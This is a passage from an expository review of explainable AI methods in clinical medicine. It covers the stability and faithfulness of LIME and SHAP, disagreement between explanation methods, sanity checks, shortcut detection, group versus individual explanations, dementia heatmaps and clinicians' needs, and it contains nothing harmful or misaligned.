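where $Z_{p_n}$ is the z-score of the current lead and $Z_\alpha$ is the z-score that the test requires. If 1,000 copies give a z-score of 0.8 and the test requires 1.64, S-LIME generates about 4,200 copies and starts again. In the sepsis example, Zhou and colleagues allowed it up to 100,000.

SHAP is usually more stable than LIME. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) explained 50 cases 50 times each in four datasets, two of them medical. Their measure, k-stability, is the largest number of top features whose attributions stay clearly apart from one another across runs. On the heart disease data, with a random forest, SHAP was more stable than LIME in 64% of cases, less stable in 26%, and tied in 10%. On the diabetes data, SHAP's attributions were practically identical in every run.

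Features with similar attributions are the most likely to change order between runs. The woman on the surgical ward had 16 points for fast breathing and 13 for oxygen. If each number varied independently between runs, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1 point, oxygen would rank above fast breathing in about 2% of runs. With a standard deviation of 3 points, that would happen in 24% of runs, and the expert would do better to present the two as joint leading factors.

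Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found SHAP explanations less stable, probably because they drew a new baseline of 100 cases for every run. With a neural network trained on diabetes data, the leading feature stayed first in about 96% of runs, but in 30% of comparisons between runs, the top three features differed by more than a benchmark they built from randomly perturbed rankings. On a larger loan dataset, even the leading feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons. Explanations of confident predictions were generally more stable, but some changed just as much.

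An expert can remove this variation by fixing the random seed, so that the software makes the same draw every time, but the list still depends on an arbitrary draw. Another option is to compress the baseline into a few typical cases. Hwang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the variation between runs. However, compression can also change what the explanation measures, and a check of repeatability alone can miss that change. On the loan data, 78% to 90% of the top-three lists from the compressed baseline differed from those from the full baseline by more than the benchmark.

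A gradient-boosted ward model can avoid much of this trouble because TreeSHAP doesn't sample groups of features, so it gives the same explanation every time for a fixed model and baseline. Retraining the model can still change the explanation. On the two smaller datasets that Hwang and colleagues tested, including the diabetes data, retraining generally changed the explanations more than redrawing the baseline did.

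Experts should also compare the explanations for nearly identical patients. In *On the interpretability of machine learning-based model for predicting hypertension*, Elshawi, Al-Mallah and Sakr (2019) applied LIME to a model built on 23,095 patients, and noted as a drawback that LIME may give very similar cases completely different explanations. For the woman on the ward, an expert could change her breathing rate from 26 to 25, which is within the error of a nurse's count, and run the explanation again. If the explanation changes a lot, the cause may be the model rather than the explanation method. The prediction of a model built from decision trees can jump at a threshold, and a faithful explanation should then jump too, so the expert needs to compare the change in the explanation with the change in the prediction.

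Experts who compare explanations from before and after a change need to allow for how much the explanations vary when the method is simply rerun. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) calls this variation the noise floor. Patel kept an income model fixed and replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band, much as a hospital might record age in decades. SHAP's attribution for age changed by more than its noise floor in all six versions of the test, but LIME's did in only two. In the other four, an expert who ran LIME once before and once after the change could have mistaken random variation for an effect of the age bands. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP across repeated runs.

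### Measuring how well the explanation matches the model

A list that stays the same in every run can still be wrong about the model. For LIME, the usual measure of faithfulness is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's predictions that the linear fit reproduces, with the copies weighted as they were in the fit. A low $R^2$ is a good reason to reject an explanation, but a high $R^2$ is only a weak reason to accept one, because explanations that differ can all have a high $R^2$. For the two-input model from the previous section, the fit with equal weights has an $R^2$ of 0.86 and gives high lactate 20 points, while the fit with the narrower weights has an $R^2$ of 0.94 and gives it 26. Patel found the same on real data, where LIME's $R^2$ stayed almost constant while its attributions changed.

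SHAP's attributions add up to the prediction with any baseline, so checking the sum can catch a programming error but not a badly chosen baseline.

A stricter test uses a model for which the expert already knows which features determine each prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues trained regressions and decision trees that used at most ten features for any prediction, so they could check LIME's explanations against a correct list. On average, LIME recovered more than 90% of the features on the list. But these models were simple enough to read directly, and nobody has a correct list for a model like eCARTv5. The result makes LIME more credible, but it doesn't show that LIME works on the models that most need explaining.

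### Comparing methods on the same patient

Without a correct list, experts often run several methods and hope that they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 said that they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction. Twenty-one had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists cared less about the exact numbers than about which features came top, in what order and with which sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures, of which the simplest is feature agreement between explanations $A$ and $B$:

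$$\text{FeatureAgreement}(A,B,k)=\frac{|\,\text{top}_k(A)\cap\text{top}_k(B)\,|}{k}$$

Suppose SHAP ranks breathing rate, oxygen and blood pressure as the top three features for the woman's prediction, and LIME ranks oxygen, breathing rate and lactate. The lists share two of their three features, so their feature agreement is 0.67. Their rank agreement is 0 because it counts only shared features in the same position, and there are none.

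Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on non-medical data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs, and found that agreement between the methods varied widely. For a model that classified news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1. For photographs divided into large regions, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked the regions very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. The methods tended to disagree more when the model was more complex.

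In one study, 25 people, mostly experienced users of explanation methods, saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. Many chose a method because of its theory, because it was recent, or because they always used it for that kind of data. About a third of the reasons given were that one explanation better matched the person's intuition. Favoring the more intuitive explanation is risky for anyone looking for faults, because an explanation that reveals a fault will often be the less intuitive one. Fourteen participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Half of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreements, and only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful.

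An expert should match the settings of two methods as closely as possible before comparing them, because different settings alone can cause disagreement. Even then, comparisons can be hard to interpret. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, Alalawi (2026) trained five kinds of model to stage liver disease from 12 features in 615 people, and found that the top five features from SHAP and LIME had between one and four in common. The SHAP lists summarised many patients, while each LIME list came from a single patient, so some of the difference is to be expected. Some overlap is also expected, because two random lists of five out of 12 features share 2.1 on average. The average overlap of 2.5 for logistic regression is therefore barely above chance, while the 4.0 for the random forest is clearly above it.

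Rare outcomes may make the problem worse. Alalawi cites Rai and colleagues' 2025 study of British lung cancer records, in which SHAP and LIME both became less consistent as the imbalance between patients with and without the outcome grew. This is relevant to a ward where at most 5% of patients deteriorate.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This may well produce a model that is easier to explain, but an expert could no longer treat agreement between methods as an independent check.

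### Scrambling the model

Some explanations look convincing even though they have little to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and applied them to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a neural network supposedly relied on.

The first test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. The second shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised almost all of the wrong labels. Both tests remove the useful patterns the network had learned, so its saliency maps should change. If a network trained on CT scans with shuffled diagnoses produced the same explanations as one trained on the correct diagnoses, those explanations could not reflect the link between scans and diagnoses.

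Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM gave almost the same maps when all the weights were random, and their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using the model. Other methods gave mixed results. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after the weights in several layers were randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative attributions was gone. A radiologist could mistake a neat outline of a lung for evidence of how the model reached its prediction.

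The weight test is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a newer kind of image model and found that the maps changed substantially, as they should.

An expert could adapt the label test to the ward by shuffling the outcomes among the training patients, retraining the model and explaining the woman's new prediction. If fast breathing still contributed 16 points, something would be wrong. LIME and SHAP will probably pass because they work from the model's predictions. A failure might well mean that the software was explaining an old version of the model. Passing shows only that the explanation depends on what the model learned.

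### Looking for faults in the model

Once the explanations have passed these tests, experts can use them to look for shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a signal that predicts the outcome in the training data but isn't reliably linked to the disease. In the best-known demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier labelled animals in snow as wolves. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning, and asked whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then added LIME's explanations and asked again.

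Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This is good evidence that explanations can expose an obvious shortcut. But snow is easy to see and to recognise as irrelevant, and no comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations. The students also never saw a good classifier, so the experiment can't show whether explanations would have made them suspicious of that too.

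Another of their experiments did include a better model. A text classifier separated Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy, partly by relying on words in the message headers. On new web pages, its accuracy fell to 57%. A version trained without many of those words was 89% accurate on the original posts and 69% accurate on the web pages. People without training in machine learning compared explanations of the two classifiers and mostly picked the one that did better on the web pages, although the other was more accurate on the original posts.

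The chest X-ray model mentioned earlier, which relied on hospital-specific marks, shows why validation can miss a shortcut. Suppose two hospitals each contribute 1,000 X-rays, and 300 patients have pneumonia at the first hospital but only 10 at the second. A model that detects only the hospital's mark could give every patient at the first a risk of 30% and every patient at the second a risk of 1%. It would be perfectly calibrated on the combined data, with an AUROC of 0.78, but within either hospital it would be no better than guessing at identifying pneumonia.

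Saliency maps would reveal this model's flaw if they highlighted the same corner of the image in patient after patient. Calculating the AUROC separately for each hospital would also reveal it, and this takes minutes and requires no explanation method. Explanations are more useful when the experts don't know which groups of patients to compare.

A saliency map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's prediction, but often not which features of those parts mattered. If it highlights a mole, the model might be using the mole's colour, its border or a hair across it. *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes an audit that addressed this problem. The researchers examined five classifiers that predict whether a skin lesion is likely to be melanoma. For each one, they trained a second AI model to produce thousands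 of altered images that the classifier would rate as more benign or more malignant. Two dermatologists then described what had changed.

Many of the changes made medical sense, such as darker, irregular pigment or a blue-white veil over the lesion. Others were dubious, including the amount of hair on the surrounding skin. Roxana Daneshjou, a senior author on the study, suggested that a classifier's training images might have included many melanomas on hairy skin. The audit relied on the judgment of only two dermatologists, but it shows that AI experts who can generate such images still need clinicians to recognise that a veil matters and hair probably doesn't.

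### Whether experts find the faults

Experts in machine learning do not always use these tools well. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) examined how data scientists work with them. According to Krishna and colleagues, the study found that the data scientists did not understand the methods well and could not use them effectively to find faults in models. Krishna and colleagues also cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at detecting a model's mistakes. The hospital therefore can't assume that its AI experts will read an explanation correctly just because they know how to compute it.

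In the wolf experiment, the shortcut was visible in the photographs. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the harder case, in which the user doesn't know what to look for. They planted artificial signals in image data, so that they knew which models relied on them, and tested three kinds of explanation, including feature attribution. The explanations were ineffective at revealing signals that the user did not already suspect, especially ones that are hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Feature attributions also sometimes pointed to a planted signal that the model did not use. An expert could therefore miss a real fault or investigate one that doesn't exist.

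*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion, that some explanations may be effective at finding unknown signals. It compared explanations from models that had learned a spurious signal with explanations from models that had not. If the two sets differ systematically, the explanations contain information about the fault. The two findings are compatible, because people can fail to notice information that the explanations contain. But the comparison requires a clean version of the suspect model, which a hospital rarely has.

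A model trained on hospital records might rely on the hour at which a nurse ordered a test, or on a missing value that reflects how one ward keeps its notes, much as an image model might rely on background blur. Experts are more likely to catch such shortcuts if they list possible ones beforehand and test each directly, for example by altering that input and checking whether the prediction changes. Developers can also make attribution methods hide a model's bias, as Patel notes, so a reassuring explanation does not prove that a model is fair.

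### What a passed check tells the clinician

If the ward model's explanations pass every test, the woman's doctor can assume that fast breathing contributes most to the 40% risk estimate, measured against the chosen baseline, and that the list will be the same if the doctor reopens the record a minute later. The doctor still can't assume that 40% is the right risk for this patient. If a patient in pain and a patient with a leaking bowel have identical recorded data, even a stable and faithful method will give them identical explanations.

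Release tests also measure reliability only across a group of patients. If the lists are stable for 95% of test patients, one patient in 20 still gets an unreliable list, and her doctor has no way of knowing. The software could check each patient's list by repeating the calculation. In Alalawi's tests, LIME took about 0.07 seconds per explanation, so 20 runs would take less than two seconds. The display could then show only the features that keep their place from run to run, or no list if none do.

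An AI expert deciding whether to release an explanation method needs to see how much its lists vary across repeated runs. A doctor with a few minutes to decide doesn't need 20 versions of a list, but she does need the software to withhold any ranking that would change if the method were run again.

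## Choosing between whole-model, group and individual explanations

Once the ward's explanations have passed these tests, an AI expert can compute one for every patient the model has scored. There are too many to read individually, so the expert combines them into a summary for one group of patients or for the whole model. A summary can show, for example, that the model relies on the time of day at one hospital but hardly uses it at another. But it leaves out details particular to each patient, so a doctor who reads it as the reason for her own patient's 40% score may be wrong.

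### Averaging the attributions

Experts mostly use two averages. If $\phi_j^{(i)}$ is the attribution of feature $j$ for patient $i$, then over $n$ patients they are

$$\text{mean}_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_j^{(i)},\qquad \text{mean absolute value}_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\phi_j^{(i)}\bigr|$$

Suppose breathing rate raises the predicted risk by 12 points for fifty patients and lowers it by 12 points for fifty others. Its mean contribution is 0, the same as if the model ignored it. Its mean absolute contribution is 12, which shows that breathing rate matters but not in which direction. The mean absolute contribution would also be 12 if breathing rate raised the predicted risk by 12 points for all hundred patients, or by 60 points for twenty of them and not at all for the rest.

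With SHAP, a mean of 0 is the normal result for a whole population. SHAP compares each patient with each baseline patient and averages the results, and swapping the two patients in a comparison reverses every sign. If the baseline is the same set of patients as the one being averaged, every comparison occurs in both directions and they all cancel. (This holds for marginal Shapley values.) The two-input model and the ward from earlier show the effect:

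| Patients | Share of ward | Predicted risk | Lactate | Blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sign | 70% | 5% | −3 | −2 |
| High lactate only | 10% | 15% | +9 | −4 |
| Low blood pressure only | 10% | 10% | −5 | +5 |
| Both signs | 10% | 40% | +17 | +13 |
| Mean | | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute value | | | 5.2 | 3.6 |

Whole-model rankings therefore use the mean absolute value, which puts lactate ahead of blood pressure here.

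The plain mean becomes useful when the expert averages over part of the ward and keeps the whole ward as the baseline. Among patients with high lactate, half of whom also have low blood pressure, the average attribution is +13 for lactate and +4.5 for blood pressure. Together these account for the 17.5-point difference between the group's average risk of 27.5% and the ward's 10%. An expert could compare hospitals or age groups in the same way. But the +4.5 for blood pressure is the average of −4 and +13, and no patient in the group has an attribution close to it.

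Random variation between runs largely cancels out in the plain mean, so a group-level explanation can be very stable even when the local explanations behind it are not. The variation does not cancel out in the mean absolute value, because a stray −3 counts the same as a stray +3. Suppose the model ignores a feature, but LIME's attributions for it are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 3 points. The feature's mean absolute value will be about 2.4 points, which could rank it above features that the model uses.

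Plotting the patients separately avoids some of these problems. A SHAP summary plot has a row for each feature, with a dot for each patient. The dot's position shows the attribution, and its colour shows whether the patient's value was high or low. The breathing rate that adds 12 points for half the patients and subtracts 12 for the other half would appear as two clumps.

Elshawi and colleagues varied one input to their hypertension model, such as age, while keeping a patient's other inputs fixed, and plotted the predicted risk as a line for each patient. Averaging these lines gives a partial dependence plot. For age, the average rose from 0.25 to 0.5 at age 65 and then stayed level. A level average can hide lines that rise for some patients and fall for others, so it helps to draw the individual lines as well. With many patients, though, the plot becomes too crowded to read.

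An expert can also explain a whole model without computing any local explanations. Elshawi and colleagues trained small decision trees to imitate their random forest across all patients. A tree with three levels reproduced about 30% of the variation in the forest's predictions, and one with four levels reproduced about 40%. A doctor could read either tree in a minute, but both miss more than half of that variation.

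### Reading an average as one patient's reason

Age was the most important feature in the hypertension model as a whole. Elshawi and colleagues also used LIME to explain the predictions for an 82-year-old and a 42-year-old, both of whom the model had wrongly classified as high risk. Age raised the older patient's predicted risk. It lowered the younger patient's, and the high prediction came from other features, including blood pressure. A doctor who knew only that age mattered most to the model would have had the younger patient's explanation backwards. (The paper's Shapley values give age the opposite sign in both cases, perhaps because they explain the probability of low risk.)

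In statistics, the ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring something about an individual from a group average. It is easy to make with attributions because the summary for a group looks just like the explanation for a patient. Suppose that among patients recovering from bowel surgery, fast breathing adds 20 points for half of them and high lactate adds 20 for the other half. The group-level explanation gives each feature 10 points. A doctor who applied it to her patient would expect two moderate problems when the patient has one serious one. Checking the calculation wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the average is correct.

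### Averaged heatmaps of the brain

Dementia researchers have used all three levels of explanation, mostly on brain scans. The explanations are usually saliency maps, or heatmaps. One common method, layer-wise relevance propagation, works backwards from the network's output, dividing it among the units of each layer until every point in the scan has a share.

To average heatmaps, researchers must first fit every brain to a standard template, so that each position corresponds to the same structure in everyone. They can then average point by point over all patients with the same diagnosis. *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment* (Singh, Brima and colleagues, 2025) instead summarised each heatmap by brain region, adding up the attributions in a region and dividing by its volume. Without that division, a region could look important merely because it is large.

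In *Interpretable machine learning for dementia*, Martin, Townend and colleagues (2023) reviewed 92 studies published by March 2022. They distinguish model-level, group-level and individual-level explanations, but one method can often produce several of these. For example, researchers can average LIME's explanations over each group of subjects to get group-level explanations. The reviewers expect individual explanations to be more useful in the clinic, where such explanations could confirm a diagnosis or inform treatment. Group-level explanations may suit research that compares diseases. They also warn that wrongly classified patients can distort a group's average, so an expert should look at those patients separately.

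An occlusion map shows how much a model's output changes when each patch of a scan is covered in turn. Martin and colleagues single out these maps as unsuitable for explaining individual patients. They argue in their review that even a map made from a single scan shows how sensitive the model is in general to losing each patch. This seems too strong, since the calculation uses the patient's own scan, and LIME, which they accept as an individual-level method, also alters parts of one case. But their caution is justified, because a brain with a blank square in it is as unrealistic as LIME's impossible patients. The output may change because of the square and not the tissue it covers, so a doctor shouldn't take a bright patch on the map as a sign of disease in that part of the patient's brain.

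Checking whether a heatmap is right is harder. In 41 of 58 imaging studies, researchers judged the explanations by comparing them with earlier research on which brain regions dementia affects. The hippocampus, which is essential for memory and shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, was among the most informative regions in 43 of 76 studies. That finding is reassuring about the models in general, but the comparison is a weak test because, when a heatmap highlights a region that nobody has linked to dementia, it can't show whether the result is an error or a discovery.

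Averaging makes the test even weaker. If 60 of 100 heatmaps highlight the hippocampus and the other 40 each highlight a different irrelevant spot, the irrelevant spots fade in the average and the hippocampus stands out. The group-level map then agrees with the textbooks even though 40 patients have a useless explanation.

Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Deep Learning Interpretability in Alzheimer's Disease Research*, replaced the informal comparison by measuring how far heatmaps from three methods overlapped with a map of Alzheimer's changes from a large meta-analysis. This is more rigorous, but Singh and colleagues object that such approaches use one fixed map as the truth for every patient. A heatmap that correctly picked up an unusual pattern of damage would score badly. Some studies in the 2023 review checked individual explanations more fairly by testing whether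 the attribution to a patient's hippocampus tracked its actual volume.

Researchers have also tried to summarise heatmaps without reducing them to one average. *Explainable concept mappings of MRI* (2024) shows the average map for each diagnosis alongside maps of the four concepts that contributed most to the classification. *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) clusters the individual heatmaps so that an expert can see whether the model reaches the same diagnosis in different ways. An average over all patients could easily hide, for example, a cluster of scans in which the network relied on the edge of the skull.

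*Constructing personalized characterizations of structural brain aberrations in patients with dementia* provides the best argument for keeping the individual maps. The researchers trained networks to tell dementia patients from healthy people, then applied them to people with mild cognitive impairment, which sometimes progresses to dementia. The individual heatmaps complemented the model's prediction in forecasting who would progress, so they held information that the prediction, a single number, did not contain. A doctor may not be able to extract that information by eye.

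### Clinicians as judges of the explanations

In none of the 92 studies did clinicians systematically validate the explanations. Since then, several groups have at least begun to ask them.

De Santi, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024) built *PIPNet3D*, a model that is readable by design. It learns a few characteristic brain regions, called prototypes, each of which counts as evidence either for Alzheimer's disease or for a healthy brain. The whole-model explanation shows all the prototypes, while a patient's explanation shows only those the model found in that patient's scan. The five versions they trained had between 4 and 11 prototypes each. Two radiologists rated all 35 prototypes, and judged 70% to be in a region that Alzheimer's typically affects and 90% to show a pattern that fitted the diagnosis they counted towards. One prototype that counted as evidence of a healthy brain showed enlarged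 ventricles, which both radiologists recognised as a possible sign of Alzheimer's.

De Santi and colleagues then removed the prototypes whose patterns didn't fit, and the model's performance did not change significantly. Two radiologists are a small panel, but the procedure is good because clinicians examine the whole model once, before release, and every later patient's explanation uses only parts they have already seen. The procedure also suggests that AI experts and clinicians could share one design, using the full set of prototypes to check the model and a selection from it to explain each prediction.

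Singh and colleagues interviewed four radiologists and two neurologists about several kinds of explanation. The radiologists found heatmaps of limited use and preferred written descriptions of the affected regions. The neurologists particularly valued a group-level explanation that assigned each patient to one of two clusters, based on the heatmap and on brain measurements. People in the "stable" cluster lost 0.02 points a year on a standard 30-point cognitive test, while people in the "converter" cluster lost 0.54. The neurologists thought knowing a patient's cluster would help them communicate with other specialists and judge whether the patient was eligible for a clinical trial.

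The names of these clusters could lead readers to commit the ecological fallacy by assuming that what is true of a group is true of each member. About 10% of the converter cluster progressed to a worse stage each year, compared with about 3.3% of the stable cluster. The difference is large enough to matter when selecting people for a trial, but about nine in ten people in the converter cluster did not progress in a given year. Singh and colleagues also built an explanation that falls between the group and individual levels. It shows how cognition changed over time in the ten people whose brains most resembled the patient's. The neurologists thought it could be useful in conversations with patients but worried that it would cause unnecessary anxiety. All of these opinions come from six people, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the neurologists may have favoured such tools from the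 start.

The approving result of another small survey could easily mislead. *A Feature-Augmented Explainable Artificial Intelligence Model for Diagnosing Alzheimer's Disease* (Al-bakri, Bejuri and colleagues, 2025) reports a trust score of 100% from five doctors, but only one trusted the system fully. The other four trusted it conditionally and wanted further clarification. The heatmaps highlighted the brain's ventricles, as the researchers had hoped, but they had given the model only the middle slice of each scan, which they chose because it shows the ventricles clearly.

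The largest of these newer efforts is a system that combines health records, clinical notes and scans to estimate a person's risk of being diagnosed with dementia within three years. In *Cerebra*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave six clinicians 40 cases each, half with a dashboard that showed the predicted risk, the patient's risk factors and the supporting evidence. The clinicians rated the risk factors as mostly accurate in 58.3% of their assessments and judged the evidence fully consistent with neurological interpretation in 61.5%. Their accuracy rose from 65.8% without the dashboard to 83.3% with it.

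That is a big improvement, but no clinician saw the predicted risk without the explanation, so the prediction alone might have produced most of it. Also, half the cases were high risk and half were low risk, whereas only about 5% of the patients in the underlying records were later diagnosed.

### Whether the model has seen patients like this one

A clinician does need the group level for one question, which is whether the model works for patients like hers. She may want to know this before asking why it gave her patient a 40% risk. She has good reason to ask about dementia models, because 67 of the 92 studies that Martin and colleagues reviewed used the same research dataset, the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative. Its participants resemble those of a clinical trial, so they tend to be older and to have more advanced disease than people in the general population. The dataset is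 also unrepresentative in ethnicity and socioeconomic status.

Only 17 of the studies tested their model on data from an outside source. The review describes one of these, by Qiu and colleagues, which had the highest reported accuracy for telling Alzheimer's patients from healthy people. The model was right 96.8% of the time on the original data, and 93.2% and 85.2% on two outside datasets. A doctor whose patient is 55 and has mild symptoms would learn more from such figures, especially if the figures covered people under 60, than from a heatmap.

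These results describe the model's performance in a group, and a group-level explanation can't replace them. The average heatmap for patients under 60 could highlight all the right regions even if the model misdiagnosed a third of those patients. Liu and colleagues report their system's diagnostic performance separately for women and men and for each main type of dementia, which is closer to what the doctor needs. The hospital could give her this information once, when the model arrives, rather than with every prediction, and have the software warn her when a patient falls outside the groups it was tested on.

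### What clinicians like and what changes their decisions

Clinicians may still prefer the whole-model view. In a pilot reported in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (Hossain, Khan and colleagues, 2026), ten cardiologists and internists reviewed three patients using several kinds of explanation from heart disease models. They rated whole-model SHAP plots 4.5 and LIME's explanations of individual patients 3.1, on a scale from 1 (not useful) to 5 (very useful). One doctor called LIME too technical for routine use.

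These ratings are weak evidence against explaining individual predictions. The doctors also saw SHAP explanations of individual patients, but the paper gives no rating for those, so LIME may have scored badly because of how it looks rather than because it explains one patient at a time. A whole-model plot can show a doctor what the model relies on, but it can't help her decide which patients to treat differently, because it is the same for every patient.

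The pilot also included counterfactual statements, which describe how a prediction would change if an input changed. For example, one statement was that lowering a patient's cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would reduce their risk by 15%. These statements scored 4.2, and one doctor liked being able to tell patients what to change. Despite the high rating, they encourage readers to mistake a change in the model's output for the effect of treatment.

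Measuring decisions tests explanations better than asking for ratings. In a 2022 randomized experiment, 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system. The advice was right for six and wrong for two. Half of the design compared two forms of explanation. Some physicians saw boxes around the parts of the X-ray that supposedly supported the diagnosis, which is a local explanation. Others saw a typical example of the diagnosis beside the patient's X-ray. The researchers called this a global explanation, but it was a prototype image, not an average over patients.

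| | Boxes on the patient's X-ray | Prototype image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time on the advice when it was right | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time on the advice when it was wrong | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

The boxes led to clearly better diagnoses when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and the experiment had few such cases. The physicians were faster with the boxes whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers also measured trust by how quickly a physician's final diagnosis moved towards the advice, and the boxes increased this kind of trust either way.

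The physicians' ratings showed no clear difference in usefulness between the two kinds of explanation, even though one kind improved their diagnoses. Ratings like those in the ten-doctor pilot could therefore miss a real effect or suggest one that doesn't exist.

The experiment supports showing a clinician an explanation of her own patient's image, at least when the advice is usually right. It did not test averaged attributions. Every physician saw some explanation, so the experiment can't show that the boxes were better than the diagnosis alone. Radiologists drew the boxes and chose the prototypes by hand to imitate a good system, and a real explanation method might have put the boxes in worse places. Even with these carefully made explanations, physicians got about three quarters of the diagnoses wrong when the advice was wrong.

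## Finding out what clinicians need from an explanation

Ratings show how much doctors liked an explanation but not what they wanted to know, so researchers talk to clinicians, usually 10 to 15 of them and often before any hospital has installed the model. LIME and SHAP don't calculate much of the information these clinicians ask for. Clinicians also tend to judge an explanation by whether it makes medical sense, which it can do without describing the model correctly.

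### Ways of asking

Interviews let a researcher follow up a vague answer and ask what a doctor would do with the information, but the doctor is often imagining a tool she has never used. For *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) interviewed 11 Dutch clinicians, including general practitioners, radiologists and surgeons, for about 30 minutes each and showed them explanations of a toy example. They warn that people with strong opinions about AI may have been more willing to take part.

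Scenario exercises are more concrete, because the clinician sees a particular patient and a particular prediction. But her answers depend on which cases the researchers chose. If every alert in the exercise is correct, the researchers don't learn how she would treat a false one.

In a think-aloud session, a clinician says what she is thinking as she works through cases. This can reveal moments of confusion that she wouldn't mention in an interview afterwards. Talking also slows her down, so the time she spends on each screen is a poor guide to how long she would spend on it on a ward.

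Co-design involves clinicians in the design, so they can raise topics the researchers did not include. Schor, Kallina and colleagues (2024), in *Meaningful Transparency for Clinicians*, worked with 15 gynaecologists in the UK and the Netherlands, using a model that outlines ovarian cancer on CT scans as their example. Ten of the gynaecologists attended a workshop, where they sorted 28 cards, each with a recommendation from research on explainable AI. Two of the four teams set aside 11 of the cards between them as less relevant. The group then added its own topic, evidence of the tool's benefits and its effects on patients. An interview about explanations might have missed this topic. However, the ten all knew each other, and a group that has to agree on one result can easily lose a minority view.

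### What clinicians ask for

The usual starting point is *What Clinicians Want* (2019), for which Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. Each heard a scenario in which a model contradicted their judgment. In the intensive care scenario, an alarm warned of an imminent cardiac arrest that the doctor hadn't suspected. In the emergency scenario, the model gave a high-risk score to a patient who looked well.

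The clinicians wanted explanations largely so that they could justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They asked which features drove the prediction, for the individual patient and across patients. They wanted to know the model's level of certainty, and suggested reporting a result only when that level was very high, because they already had too many alarms. Those in intensive care wanted to see what change in the patient had led to the prediction. The clinicians would tolerate a less accurate model if they understood where it fell short, such as when it lacked part of the patient's history.

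Tonekaboni and colleagues concluded that an explanation should affect what the clinician does next. Their example is age, which can be an important feature but useless to a doctor who would do the same thing for a patient of any age. An AI expert would want to see age in the explanation, because it shows what the model relies on.

The researchers considered ten interviews enough because no new themes were coming up, which suggests that similar clinicians would have said much the same. But most of the ten already knew about machine learning in medicine, and some may have been involved in research on it, so their list is a better guide to what clinicians interested in the subject want than to what other clinicians want.

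*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026) tested how clinicians react to conflicting explanations, which worry AI experts. Seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units looked at a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient's early warning score will trigger an alarm. For each prediction, the prototype listed the three main factors according to each of two explanation methods. For one patient, the vital sign that later triggered the alarm was first on one method's list and missing from the other's. For another patient, both lists included the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

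The disagreements didn't bother the clinicians much, provided that the alerts were accurate. Twelve of the 14 described the explanation as a prompt to review the patient or as one piece of information among many. One senior nurse said she would take an alert seriously even if the explanation was poor. This is a sensible way to use a warning, but both alerts in the exercise were correct, and a nurse on a ward doesn't know whether an alert is correct when she reads it. Another senior nurse wondered whether anyone would want the explanation. If it only prompts someone to check the patient, the alert might do that without it.

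Clinicians who want an explanation seem to like SHAP's bar charts. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) showed 15 German cardiovascular professionals three explanations of the same prediction, that a patient's heart failure was about to get suddenly worse. One was a SHAP chart of seven blood values. Another was a table of counterfactuals, altered blood values that would lower the predicted risk. The third came from Anchors, a method that finds a simple rule sufficient to produce the prediction. Its rule used only two blood values. Twelve of the 15 professionals ranked SHAP first.

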